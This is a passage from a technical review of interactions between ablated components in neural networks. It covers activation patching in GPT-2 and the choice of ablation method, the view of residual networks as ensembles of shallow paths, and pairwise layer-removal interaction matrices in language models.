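where H̄ is the Hessian of the output measure, averaged over the parallelogram that the four states of the stream span. The proof applies the fundamental theorem of calculus twice, once along each displacement. The size of INT can't exceed the lengths of the two displacements multiplied together and by the largest curvature in the parallelogram. It is zero if either displacement is zero, or if the downstream map, meaning everything from the stream to the output measure, is affine (a linear function plus a constant) over that region. Most of the small programs that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested in transformers compiled from code have no interaction of this kind.

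They also moved the outputs of six GPT-2 heads gradually from the clean value to the corrupted one, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved. The growth was linear because only one of the two displacements changed.

I_ij can be nonzero for components in different layers even when the downstream map is affine. Suppose the second of two layers is linear, f₂(h) = Ah, and the performance measure is linear too. The damage from ablating either layer alone includes the loss of Af₁(h₀), the part of the second layer's output that depends on the first, so adding the two damages counts it twice. The interaction therefore equals minus the contribution of that part, even though nothing in this network is curved. Measuring in logits removes the curvature of the loss but keeps this term.

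### Patching in two directions

INT is the difference between two common measures of a component's importance, noising and denoising. Noising, which is the same operation as resample ablation, puts a component's corrupted value into a clean run and measures what breaks. Denoising puts the clean value into a corrupted run and measures what recovers. The two can disagree, as Heimersheim and Nanda explain, because restoring one input of an AND gate has no effect while the other is still corrupted, and corrupting one input of an OR gate has no effect while the other is still clean.

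Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads of several models in both directions and compared the rankings. One of their tasks is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ball to" with the name that appears only once. In the greater-than task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

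| Task and corruption | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, all names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, all names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

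The noising and denoising rankings of heads agree when the two prompts are nearly identical, as the formula predicts for small displacements, but can differ greatly when all names are replaced. In GPT-2 small, one head that copies the answer to the output adds 2.58 logits under denoising, the most of any head, but only 0.29 under noising, where it ranks twelfth. An interaction matrix built from ablations describes pairs in a mostly clean run, while one built by restoring components to a corrupted run would describe pairs in a mostly corrupted run. An experimenter who picks a smaller corruption will also find weaker interactions in the same model.

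### The replacement value

The size of the displacement also depends on what the ablation inserts. Li and Janson compared ablation types on IOI in GPT-2 small. Optimal ablation inserts the constant that does the least damage. For the median head or MLP, it did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. They attribute the excess damage to spoofing, the false information that the inserted values carry. Because the interaction depends on the product of two displacements, a replacement that causes an unnecessarily large displacement can inflate the interaction more than it inflates the damage from either ablation alone.

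The choice of ablation method also affects which components appear important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from a matched corrupted prompt. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zero ablation, about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation, and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

Resampling can create an interaction by putting contradictory information in the residual stream. Suppose two heads both carry the name "Mary" forward. Resampling one head from a prompt with the name "Alice" leaves both names in the stream, while resampling both heads from that prompt leaves only "Alice". If later layers handle the conflict badly, each single ablation does extra damage that the joint ablation avoids, and the pair looks subadditive. Drawing the two replacements from prompts with different names would bring the conflict back in the joint ablation.

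Some interactions persist when the ablation method changes. On the greater-than task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed pairs among the first four MLPs of GPT-2 small, numbered 0 to 3. Under mean ablation, removing MLP 1 caused a drop of 0.374 logits, removing MLP 2 caused a drop of 0.517, and removing both caused a drop of 1.107, an interaction of +0.216. Under resampling, the interaction was +0.194, and the interactions for all six pairs kept their signs. Su and colleagues ran a similar check on whole layers, and the interactions between neighbours remained when they replaced the removed layers with their average update instead of skipping them.

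### Shared normalisation

Layer normalisation rescales the whole stream at once, so it links otherwise unrelated components. Suppose a stream has two coordinates, and the first holds the evidence for the correct answer and has the value 3. Heads A and B each write 2 into the second coordinate, which the unembedding ignores. The vector (3, 4) has length 5, so if normalisation rescales it to length 10, the answer's coordinate becomes 6. Without one head, the vector is (3, 2) and the coordinate becomes 8.3. Without both, it is (3, 0) and the coordinate becomes 10. The damages are −2.3, −2.3 and −4, so the interaction is about +0.6 even though neither head writes to the answer's coordinate.

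Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, separated this effect in real models. If S is the normalisation factor before ablating a head that feeds only the final stream, and S′ the factor afterwards, the correct token's logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, the amount it writes towards the correct token. The first term rescales the contributions of everything else. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which makes S/S′ greater than 1 and amplifies whatever is left. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most, this happened on 91% of tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

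The amplification looks like later components compensating for the loss, although no component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it offsets very roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, or freezing the normalisation factor at its original value during the ablation. Comparing interaction matrices measured with and without frozen factors would show how much of each entry comes from normalisation.

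The rest of the network is still nonlinear when the factor is frozen. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models to run with a constant factor at every layer, with a small increase in loss. The standard estimate of a head's direct effect, which treats the factor as fixed, had an average error of 49% in ordinary GPT-2 small and no error in the modified model. But attribution patching, which predicts the result of an intervention from gradients, was no more accurate in the modified model. Its errors must come largely from other nonlinear parts, such as attention and the MLPs, which can also produce interactions.

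### Averages and noise

Averaging over prompts can cancel opposite interactions, which is a practical concern because effects in real models vary widely from prompt to prompt. Rushing and Nanda plotted the effect of ablating single heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 individual tokens. The change in the logit often had little relation to the head's direct effect, and on some tokens the ablation improved the prediction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied 26 heads involved in IOI, and for 22 of them the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts exceeded its mean.

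A small average interaction can mislead. In one of their pair measurements, the mean interaction between a head and a group of three heads it was thought to back up was −0.015 logits over 1,000 prompt pairs, with a 95% interval of ±0.016. The mean is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the width of the interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.26 from prompt to prompt, so individual prompts often have interactions many times larger than the mean, in both directions.

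Sampling error is a separate problem. Each entry I_ij combines four measured averages, so if each average has a standard error s and the errors are independent, I_ij has a standard error of 2s. If losses vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, using a separate sample of 1,000 prompts for each average gives I_ij a standard error of 0.032, which is too large to reliably detect an interaction of 0.02. Running all four models on the same prompts removes most of this noise, because a prompt that is hard for one model is usually hard for the others. If the interaction computed prompt by prompt has a standard deviation of 0.1, its standard error over 1,000 prompts is 0.003.

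Noise also biases summaries such as the interaction share. Positive and negative errors cancel in a mean but not in a mean of absolute values, so even a perfectly additive network would show a positive share. Small samples also affected Su and colleagues' search for the best layers to remove. With 16 text sequences of 256 tokens, the best set of layers on those sequences was also the best on test sequences in 13 of 17 settings. With 64 sequences, agreement rose to 100% on the two models they resampled.

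### Redundancy under other tests

Garcia compares several alternatives to joint removal for testing whether two layers are redundant. Replacement copies one layer's weights into the other's position, so one function runs twice. Interchange swaps the two layers, so both functions still run but in the opposite order. For each test, Garcia measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change.

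The interchange and replacement tests can lead to different choices of layers to prune. In Qwen3-8B, removing three layers chosen by interchange raised perplexity by 10.2%, while removing three chosen by replacement raised it by 48.1%, and the 95% intervals for the two perplexities don't overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B the increases were nearly equal, at 40.3% and 39.1%. Replacement did little harm for most pairs of neighbouring layers in Llama, but no neighbouring pair in Qwen came close to being replaceable. Averaging the weights of two layers can fail badly even when the layers are similar by both interchange and replacement.

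A block of similar layers in a swap matrix therefore needn't appear as a block in an interaction matrix. Two layers that make the same small correction would pass both of Garcia's swap tests, whether the model needs the correction once or twice. If either layer alone is enough, I_ij would be large and positive, but if the model needs both, I_ij could be zero.

### Controls for an interaction matrix

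An experimenter should compute the interaction matrix in logits as well as in loss, because an interaction that appears only in the loss may come entirely from the curvature of the loss as a function of the logits. Ordinary text has no single wrong answer to compare with the correct next token, so Rushing and Nanda use the correct token's logit minus the average logit over the vocabulary. When a logit difference is available, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately, because an intervention that simply breaks the model also shrinks the difference between them.

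Repeating the measurement with a second type of ablation, such as resample ablation after mean ablation, guards against effects of the inserted value. An interaction that changes sign between the two is poor evidence about the model's computation.

The four runs used to compute an entry need the same prompts and, under resampling ablation, the same replacement prompts. Computing I_ij separately for each prompt then gives a mean, a confidence interval and the spread across prompts. If every true interaction were zero, about 515 of the 95% intervals for the 10,296 head pairs in GPT-2 small would still exclude zero by chance, so a few "significant" pairs are little evidence of interaction without a correction for the number of tests.

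Anyone who searches a matrix for blocks will find some, because the search selects strong entries. A proposed block should therefore interact more strongly than random sets of the same size. Those sets should come from the same depths, since nearby layers tend to interact whatever their function. Garcia's pruning results show how much a random baseline can change the interpretation. Removing three randomly chosen layers from Llama-3.1-8B degraded performance by 40.4%, no worse in practice than either guided choice. In Qwen3-8B, a random choice degraded it by 17.2%, far less than the 48.1% from replacement.

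An untrained network with the same architecture has the same skip connections, normalisation and softmax, so interactions that also appear there are not evidence of a learned computation. Garcia followed two Pythia models through training and found that the gap between replacement and interchange distances grew from initialisation, so at least that pattern depends on training. An untrained model predicts almost uniformly, so ablation barely changes its loss, and its components may write so little to the residual stream that their effects look additive. It is therefore fairer to compare changes in logits, using ablations that move the stream by the same fraction of its norm in both networks.

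## Residual networks as ensembles of shallow paths

The best-known argument that a trained network resembles an ensemble is based on ablation experiments. In 2016, Veit and colleagues deleted blocks from residual image classifiers and found that most deletions did little harm. Their explanation was that a residual network has so many paths from input to output that losing some of them has little effect.

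### The unraveled view

The argument starts by substituting the block equation into itself. The last of three blocks computes

y₃ = y₂ + f₃(y₂)

Replacing y₂ with y₁ + f₂(y₁), and then y₁ with y₀ + f₁(y₀), gives

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

Veit and colleagues describe a residual network as a collection of paths from input to output, which they call the unraveled view. At each block, data can go through the block's function or along the skip connection, so three blocks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths and n blocks give 2ⁿ. The length of a path is the number of functions it passes through. One path skips every function, n paths pass through exactly one, and one path passes through all of them. In a network with 54 blocks, more than 95% of the paths pass through 19 to 35 functions.

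Deleting f₂ closes every path that passes through it, which is half of them, whereas a feed-forward network has only one path to lose.

### Deleting and reordering blocks

For their main test, Veit and colleagues trained a 110-layer residual network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They then deleted each block in turn, leaving its skip connection in place. For comparison, they also trained a 15-layer VGG, a feed-forward image network. Deleting any single VGG layer raised its error to about 90%, the rate expected from guessing. In the residual network, error rose noticeably only when they deleted one of the few downsampling blocks, which reduce the resolution of the internal image. A 200-layer residual network with 66 blocks, trained on the larger ImageNet collection, gave similar results, though its downsampling blocks mattered more.

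Neither residual network was trained to cope with missing blocks. A network trained with stochastic depth, which randomly skips blocks during training, was only slightly more resilient to the deletion of a single block.

They then deleted several random blocks at once from the CIFAR-10 network. Error rose smoothly from 6.1% in the intact network to about 20% after ten deletions, and performance dropped severely by twenty deletions. Ten deletions leave 2⁴⁴ of the 2⁵⁴ paths, or about one in a thousand (the paper's figure of one in a million is a mistake). When they swapped random pairs of blocks of compatible size, error also rose smoothly as the order became more scrambled.

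An ensemble of separately trained networks also degrades smoothly as it loses members, and this resemblance is the main evidence for the comparison. *BlockDrop* (2017), which presents a method for choosing which blocks to run on each image, takes the deletion results to suggest that blocks don't depend strongly on one another. But the deletion experiments either remove one block at a time or average over random sets of removed blocks. They don't measure the joint damage from removing a particular pair, so they don't provide an interaction matrix.

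### Short paths in training

Deleting blocks removes a larger share of long paths than of short ones. When d of a network's n blocks are deleted, the fraction of paths of length x that survives is C(n−d, x)/C(n, x), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. After ten of 54 blocks are deleted, 34% of the paths of length 5 survive, 8% of those of length 11 and 0.04% of those of length 27. If short paths account for most of the network's performance, deleting blocks should reduce performance less than the drop in the total number of paths suggests.

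To find out which paths matter in training, Veit and colleagues measured the gradient, the signal used to adjust the weights. They ran images forward through the whole trained network, then sent the gradient back through k randomly chosen functions and along the skip connections everywhere else. The gradient that reached the input shrank roughly exponentially with k. For each path length k, they multiplied the average gradient size by the number of paths of that length. Nearly all the total came from paths 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers) long, which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

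A simple formula reproduces this range. If each block multiplies the gradient by β, paths of length k contribute in proportion to C(54, k)βᵏ. With β at about one quarter, the contribution peaks near 11 blocks and lies almost entirely between 5 and 17. However, the calculation adds up the sizes of gradients that might partly cancel. The forward pass also used every block, so no short path ran by itself.

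Veit and colleagues also trained a new network with only 23 random blocks active in each batch, which gave paths about 11.5 blocks long on average. Its error was 5.96%, not statistically significantly different from the ordinary network's 6.10%. Long paths therefore seem unnecessary for training. But this network learned to work with more than half its blocks missing, so its low error is weak evidence about how blocks depend on each other after ordinary training.

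Abdi and Nahavandi (2016), in *Multi-Residual Networks*, tested the idea by building shallow networks with many paths. Each of their blocks adds the outputs of k functions that all read the same input:

x_next = x + f¹(x) + f²(x) + … + fᵏ(x)

With n blocks, this gives 2ᵏⁿ ways of including or skipping the functions. The functions within a block can't use each other's outputs, so the longest chain has only n functions. All the networks in the next table have about 1.7 million parameters.

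| Network | Layers | Functions per block | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original residual network | 110 | 1 | 6.61% |
| Later residual design | 110 | 1 | 6.37% |
| Multi-residual | 14 | 10 | 6.42% |
| Multi-residual | 8 | 23 | 7.37% |

The 14-layer network nearly matches the accuracy of the much deeper ones, which Abdi and Nahavandi take as support for the ensemble view. The result does show that CIFAR-10 doesn't require a hundred sequential steps, but two networks can reach the same accuracy by different computations, so the 110-layer network may still use its depth. Error also rises when a network is too shallow. Among smaller models with 0.29 million parameters, an 8-layer multi-residual network had an error of 9.28%, against 7.75% for a 24-layer residual network.

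### An ensemble that deepens

The balance between short and long paths can change while a network trains. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, derived a weight for the paths of each length r in a network with p layers:

ε_r ∝ C(p−1, r−1) βʳ

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose which layers a path passes through, and β grows with the overall scale of the network's weights. In a very deep network, nearly all the ensemble's weight is on paths whose lengths fall in a narrow band around pβ/(1+β). For p = 100 layers, that length is about 33 when β is 0.5 and about 67 when β is 2.

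With a common weight initialisation, β equals the probability that a neuron is active, so it is below 1 and the band lies at less than half the network's depth. During training, the scale tends to grow once the short paths have learned what they can, which moves the band towards longer paths. In networks with batch normalisation, the normalisation's adjustable multipliers control this scale. Littwin and Wolf trained a 10-layer residual network to distinguish 50 clusters of random points and saw the multipliers increase. In a network without batch normalisation, the weights grew.

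The theory assumes that neurons switch on and off independently and that a limited set of distinct weights is spread evenly over the network, which Littwin and Wolf acknowledge is not true of real networks. Their experiments support the predicted growth in scale but don't directly measure how much each path length contributes to a trained classifier. The result is compatible with the short paths that Veit and colleagues found after training, since the band of contributing path lengths can shift toward longer paths and still lie well below half the network's depth. If the band does shift, learning strengthens the paths on which blocks use each other's outputs, and an ablation early in training may show less dependence between blocks than one at the end.

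### What a smooth curve says about pairs

The average damage from random deletions has an exact relation to the interaction terms μ defined earlier. The damage from deleting a set S is the sum of μ(R) over all the subsets R of S. If S is a random set of k blocks out of n, it contains a given set of r blocks with probability C(k, r)/C(n, r). Multiplying by the number of such sets, C(n, r), and by their mean interaction m_r gives

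D_k = Σ C(k, r) m_r, summed over r from 1 to k

where D_k is the mean damage from deleting k random blocks. The first two values are

D₁ = m₁
D₂ = 2m₁ + m₂

so m₂ = D₂ − 2D₁ is the average of all the entries in the interaction matrix. The later points on the curve bring in the averages for triples and larger sets.

For ten deletions, the formula is

D₁₀ = 10m₁ + 45m₂ + 120m₃ + …

The ten-block deletions raised the CIFAR-10 error by about 14 percentage points. If the blocks' effects were additive, the average single deletion would raise it by about 1.4 points. Veit and colleagues saw no noticeable effect from most single deletions, so the true average is probably lower, and if it is, the interactions must be positive on balance. Suppose, for illustration, that a single deletion raises the error by 0.5 points on average and that there are no interactions beyond pairs. Then m₂ is 0.2 points,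 and pairs account for 9 of the 14 points. The error curve can therefore be smooth even when interactions cause most of the damage.

The 54 blocks form 1,431 pairs. A mean interaction of 0.2 points could come from a small interaction in every pair, or from interactions of 5 points in 57 pairs and none in the rest. Large interactions of opposite sign could also cancel out in the mean. In the following example, deleting any one of four blocks (A, B, C and D) causes 10 points of damage. In the second network, A and B partly back each other up (I = +10), C and D form a chain (I = −10), and there are no other interactions.

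| Blocks deleted | Damage, additive network | Damage, interacting network |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 10 | 10 |
| A and B | 20 | 30 |
| C and D | 20 | 10 |
| Any other pair | 20 | 20 |
| Mean over the six pairs | 20 | 20 |
| A, B and one other | 30 | 40 |
| C, D and one other | 30 | 20 |
| Mean over the four triples | 30 | 30 |
| All four | 40 | 40 |

Average damage rises in the same straight line in both networks, from 10 to 20, 30 and 40. The averages don't reveal either interaction, though each is as large as the damage from a single deletion. The networks can be told apart only by how much the damage varies among deletions of the same size, and in practice some of that variation also comes from single deletions doing unequal damage.

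The damage from deleting layers can vary widely with the choice of layers. *Auto-tuning of Deep Neural Networks by Conflicting Layer Removal* (2021) reports that a 120-layer residual network trained on CIFAR can lose more than 60% of its layers with only a minor effect on error when the layers are selected by a criterion. Deleting 20 random blocks, 37% of the total, severely damaged the network of Veit and colleagues. The two networks differ, so the comparison is rough.

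Tomar (2026), in *Searching for Task-Specific Vision Paths*, skipped eight of the 32 transformer blocks in the image-processing part of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about pictures. The intact model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly. Accuracy averaged 47.0% over three random sets of eight blocks, and it was 72.4% when Tomar skipped the eight blocks that did least damage alone. A search over combinations found a set that reached 75.9%. Most of the gap between random and searched sets therefore comes from differences in how much damage each block does alone, and choosing blocks that are safe to skip together adds 3.5 points. Skipping the least damaging run of eight consecutive blocks gave 41.0%, below the average for random sets, which suggests that removing neighbouring blocks together may be especially damaging.

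### How far the word "ensemble" fits

In a standard ensemble, each member computes its own answer from the input, and the answers are averaged. The paths of a residual network don't have separate answers, because the last term of the unraveled equation applies f₃ to a sum, and a nonlinear function of a sum generally differs from the sum of its values on the parts. For example, suppose f₃(x) is x − 1 when x is above 1, and zero otherwise. If two paths each deliver 1, f₃ outputs zero for either path alone but 1 for their sum, and no rule divides that output between the two paths.

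If every function were linear, the equation would split into 2ⁿ separate terms, one for each path. Even then, deleting blocks wouldn't be additive, because the sum of two single damages counts the paths through both blocks twice, as in the earlier case of two linear layers. With a linear performance measure,

I_ij = −(total contribution of the paths through both i and j)

Suppose all output comes from paths of length 11 in a 54-block network, each contributing equally. Deleting one block then removes 20.4% of the output and deleting two removes 36.9%, so the interaction is −3.8%, or about a tenth of the joint damage. A network that was a sum of short paths would therefore have an interaction matrix with small negative entries. The block interactions are zero only if paths through two or more blocks contribute nothing.

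In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a residual network's output is literally an average over its subnetworks. They ran every combination of active blocks in two ImageNet classifiers, which meant 256 combinations for ResNet-18, with 8 blocks, and 65,536 for ResNet-34, with 16. The average output of all the subnetworks picked the same class as the full network on only 0.6% of images for ResNet-18 and 2.5% for ResNet-34. Rescaling the average doesn't help, because it points in a different direction from the full network's output.

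A subnetwork with four active blocks contains 16 paths rather than one, and Yan and colleagues say their result leaves the structural description in terms of paths intact. But the result rules out treating the network's output as the average of the subnetworks' outputs. The subnetworks also share weights and train together, so their errors may lack the independence that makes averaging useful. Veit and colleagues concede that residual networks "are not strict ensembles", and Littwin and Wolf have the same reservation because the paths depend on one another.

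### Iterative refinement

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, offer a rival explanation of the same resilience, in which blocks work in sequence. They object that the ensemble view doesn't explain how a block can still function when deletions change its input. They propose that all the blocks in a stage, meaning those between two changes of resolution, estimate the same features. The first block makes a rough estimate and the later ones improve it. Deleting a block then gives the next one a poorer estimate, but still the kind of input it normally receives. The network can tolerate shuffled blocks within a stage for the same reason, although it could still come to depend on a particular order.

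They cite a visualisation of one filter in a 50-layer network. After the first block of a stage, six of the nine image patches that activated the filter most showed shiny reflections and three showed light sources. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed reflections, so the filter had become more selective for the same feature.

Greff and colleagues formalise the idea by requiring each block's estimate of every feature to be correct on average. On 5,000 ImageNet images, the mean estimation error of a 50-layer network was close to zero in the first three of its four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. The shrinking spread is weaker evidence than it looks if the stage's final output is used as the true value, because a running sum usually gets closer to its final value as fewer additions remain.

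Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, derived a more specific prediction. If each block changes its input h_j only slightly, the final loss is approximately

L(h_final) ≈ L(h_i) + Σ F_j(h_j) · ∂L/∂h_j

where the sum runs over the blocks after h_i. Training lowers the loss, so it should push each block's output F_j to point against the gradient of the loss. In four kinds of residual network on CIFAR-10, the outputs did point that way on average at every block, most strongly in the later ones.

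The early blocks behaved differently in two of the four designs, which had few other layers to transform the image. In those two, the first block changed its input by up to twice the input's size, and removing it was catastrophic. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks tend to build new features while later ones refine them. The refining blocks still differ from one another. Forcing the later blocks of each stage to share weights made results much worse until the researchers gave each use of a block its own normalisation settings. Even then, the 110-layer network's error was 6.62%, compared with 6.13% without sharing.

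Both explanations have a simpler basis in the small size of the blocks' outputs. *Multi-level Residual Networks from Dynamical Systems View* (2017) treats each block as a small time step and reports that, apart from the first block of each stage, the outputs are tiny compared with the inputs. Removing or swapping such blocks changes little, whatever they compute. Together, the blocks are still essential. When Yan and colleagues halved the output of every block in ResNet-18, about 95% of its predictions changed.

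Refinement can also produce a smooth deletion curve with no ensemble at all. Suppose each of six blocks reads the current estimate and moves it halfway to the correct value, starting from an error of 64. The error falls to 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. Deleting any one block leaves an error of 2, and deleting any two leaves 4. The damages are 1 and 3, so every pair has an interaction of

3 − 1 − 1 = +1

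which is a third of the joint damage. Deleting k blocks costs 2ᵏ − 1, a smooth curve in which the interaction terms of every order equal 1. The interactions are positive because the remaining blocks make larger corrections when one is missing. With smaller steps they fade. If each block closes only a tenth of the gap, the interaction is about 5% of the joint damage.

The refinement example and the linear sum of short paths therefore predict interactions of opposite sign. The faster-than-additive damage inferred from the CIFAR-10 curve fits refinement better, but classification error also makes independent contributions look superadditive when the intact network classifies inputs correctly by a wide margin. Measuring the pairwise interaction matrix in logits would be a better test.

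### The missing matrix

No published study of a residual image network appears to report the two-block deletions needed for such a matrix. Tomar defines the same interaction term for transformer blocks and reports two of the three accuracy drops needed to calculate it for blocks 5 and 28. Skipping block 28 lowered accuracy by 0.14 percentage points, and skipping both lowered it by 0.95, but the text does not give the drop for block 5 alone. On the 1,480 test questions, these drops amount to 2 and 14 fewer correct answers, so the interaction would depend on a small number of questions.

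Yan and colleagues have run every combination needed for a pairwise ablation matrix of ResNet-18 or ResNet-34, but their published interactions are measured by switching residual functions on, starting from a network with all of them off. Pairs of blocks account for only about 3% of the total squared size of the interaction terms in ResNet-18 and about 0.02% in ResNet-34. Groups of 5 blocks account for the largest share in ResNet-18, and groups of 10 in ResNet-34. Single blocks account for less than 1% in either network, so both are far from additive over the full range from no blocks to all of them.

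That doesn't settle whether they are additive near the intact state. Suppose a network of 8 blocks works perfectly with any 6 of them and fails with fewer. Deleting one or two blocks does no damage, so every entry in its interaction matrix is zero. If we instead start with all the blocks deleted and add them back, each group of 6 has an interaction term of +1, each group of 7 a term of −6, and the full group a term of +21. The redundancy that makes the network look additive under small deletions appears as large high-order interactions when we start from the empty network.

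I_ij for the intact network equals minus the sum of the upward terms for every set that contains both i and j. There are 64 such terms per pair in ResNet-18 and 16,384 in ResNet-34. Because the terms can cancel, I_ij can't be calculated from their average squared sizes. It can be calculated from the raw outputs, and calculating it for every pair in ResNet-18 requires only 37 of the 256 combinations: the intact network, 8 single deletions and 28 pair deletions. Researchers have already made the corresponding measurements on the layers of language models.

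## Interactions between transformer layers

In October 2026, Su and colleagues published what is probably the most complete measurement of how the layers of language models interact. They divided four models into groups of two adjacent layers and removed every set of groups up to a limit, which produced about 53,000 pruned models in all. For each one, they recorded how much the loss rose on 16 short passages from Wikipedia.

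| Model | Groups | Critical groups | Most groups removed | Interaction share, two removed | Interaction share, most removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14 | 4 | 6 | 21% | 50% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17 | 5 | 6 | 15% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 3 | 6 | 7% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 3 | 4 | 11% | 22% |

When two groups are removed, the joint damage differs from the sum of the individual damages by 7% to 21% of the joint damage on average. This percentage grows as more groups are removed, partly because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of groups, from one pair among two groups to fifteen among six. For Qwen3-1.7B, Su and colleagues also removed individual layers, up to three at a time, which gives a complete matrix of 378 layer pairs with the same structure as the group matrix.

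### A negative corner and a positive band

Behind these shares are two patterns of opposite sign.

Each model has a few critical groups, usually at the start, and removing any one of them alone more than doubles perplexity. Saturation makes the interactions between these groups strongly negative.

The first layers interact negatively with each other, but interactions among all the other groups are positive and shrink with distance. Su and colleagues fitted the decay with e^(−d/λ), where d is the distance in layers, and found λ ranging from 2.9 layers in Gemma to 6.4 in Llama. An interaction therefore halves over about 2 layers in Gemma and 4.4 in Llama, and it is close to zero beyond about 10 layers.

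Most pairs lie outside the band. Of the 120 pairs of groups in Llama, 15 are neighbours and 55 are at least 12 layers apart, which helps explain why Llama's share for two groups is only 7%.

Because of the band, removing a run of consecutive layers should be especially damaging, since such a run contains as many close pairs as possible. When four or more groups were removed, the best set to remove was always split into two or three separate runs, and removing the best single run gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher. With three groups removed, a single run was still the best choice in both Qwen models. Two other results are consistent with this pattern. Tomar found that skipping eight consecutive blocks of a vision model did more harm than skipping eight random ones. Garcia found that skipping layers 5, 13 and 15 of GPT-2 Medium together raised perplexity by 22.3%, while the increases from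 skipping each one alone add up to 17.0%. Measured in loss, the gap is 18% of the joint damage.

These matrices show how layers interact when the model predicts Wikipedia text, and other tasks depend on different layers. Su and colleagues removed eight of Llama's 32 layers, chosen to limit the increase in loss on Wikipedia text. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 68% to 27%, and guessing gives 25%. When they instead removed a block of late layers, the model scored 67%, with the same linear repair (described below) applied in both cases. An interaction matrix measured on MMLU questions could therefore look quite different.

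### Why the pairwise optimum fails

With three groups removed, pairwise terms account for 52% to 76% of the non-additivity, and three-way terms account for the rest. Choosing which layers to prune from single and pairwise terms alone still worked badly. Su and colleagues added up the single damages and pairwise interactions for every candidate set and picked the set with the lowest total. The chosen sets had perplexities 189 to 226,000 times higher than the true optimum.

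The critical groups cause the failure. In the earlier example of saturation, removing one critical layer does 7 units of damage and removing two does 7.8. We can suppose that all pairs behave alike and that removing more layers does no further damage.

| Critical layers removed | Actual damage | Damage predicted from singles and pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 2.4 |
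| 4 | 7.8 | −9.2 |

Every pair contributes −6.2, and the number of pairs soon exceeds the number of layers, so the formula predicts that removing four of the most important layers would improve the model. Positive higher-order terms, which a pairwise model omits, cancel the excess (the three-way term is +5.4 here). A greedy search avoids the problem by removing one group at a time and measuring the pruned model at each step. It found the true optimum in 13 of 20 cases.

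### Where the positive band comes from

Su and colleagues tested several explanations for the positive interactions between neighbouring layers. The curvature of the loss doesn't account for them, as described earlier.

The interaction between neighbours is not caused by later layers losing a constant input. When Su and colleagues replaced each removed group with its average update, the mean interaction was +0.55, compared with +0.38 for plain skipping.

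Su and colleagues measured how much of each removed group's update the later layers restored. This amount had a rank correlation of only 0.17 with the pairwise terms, compared with 0.72 for distance in depth. The low correlation gives little support to the idea that groups interact because later layers restore part of a missing group's update, and do so less well when two groups are missing.

The explanation that neighbouring layers do similar work has some support. Among groups the same distance apart, those with more similar updates also interacted more strongly in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama (correlations of 0.37 and 0.36). The correlation was weak in Qwen3-14B (0.11) and absent in Gemma (−0.06). In the previous section's example of iterative refinement, all pairs of blocks interact equally, whatever their distance, so refinement could produce a band only if nearby layers work on the same features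 and distant layers on different ones.

Repairing the model after the removal tells us more about what is lost. The repair fits a matrix by least squares and applies it to the MLP output of the last layer before the gap, so that the residual stream comes as close as possible to its normal state at the end of the removed run. At the largest number of groups removed, the repair lowered the interaction share from 62% to 36% in Qwen3-1.7B, from 66% to 52% in Gemma, from 57% to 28% in Llama and from 25% to 15% in Qwen3-14B. (The shares before repair are higher than in the table above, probably because they leave out sets with critical groups.)

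Using a linear map as the replacement reduces the interactions, but using a constant does not. Much of what neighbouring layers contribute jointly must therefore vary with the text in a way that a linear function of the preceding layer's output can predict. The repair is far from complete. With six groups removed from Llama, it lowered the best achievable perplexity from 84.2 to 35.1, compared with 13.7 for the intact model.

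Repair also changes which layers are best to remove. One matrix covers a whole run of consecutive layers, including the interactions between them, so the best set becomes one or two runs. Choosing the best set without repair and then repairing it gives a perplexity 5% to 33% higher than the lowest achievable with repair.

The positive band may not hold for every kind of transformer. *Accordion* (2026) studies a looped model, which runs some of its layers more than once. Removing six or nine adjacent layers together raised the loss by only 16% to 27% of the sum of the increases from removing each layer alone, a strongly subadditive result. For two sets of six spaced layers, the ratios were 84% and 93%. Adjacent pairs varied widely, with a ratio of 47% for layers 10 and 11 but 97% for layers 9 and 10. The adjacent and spaced sets contain different layers, so spacing may not explain the difference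 between them.

### How much one layer's output depends on another's

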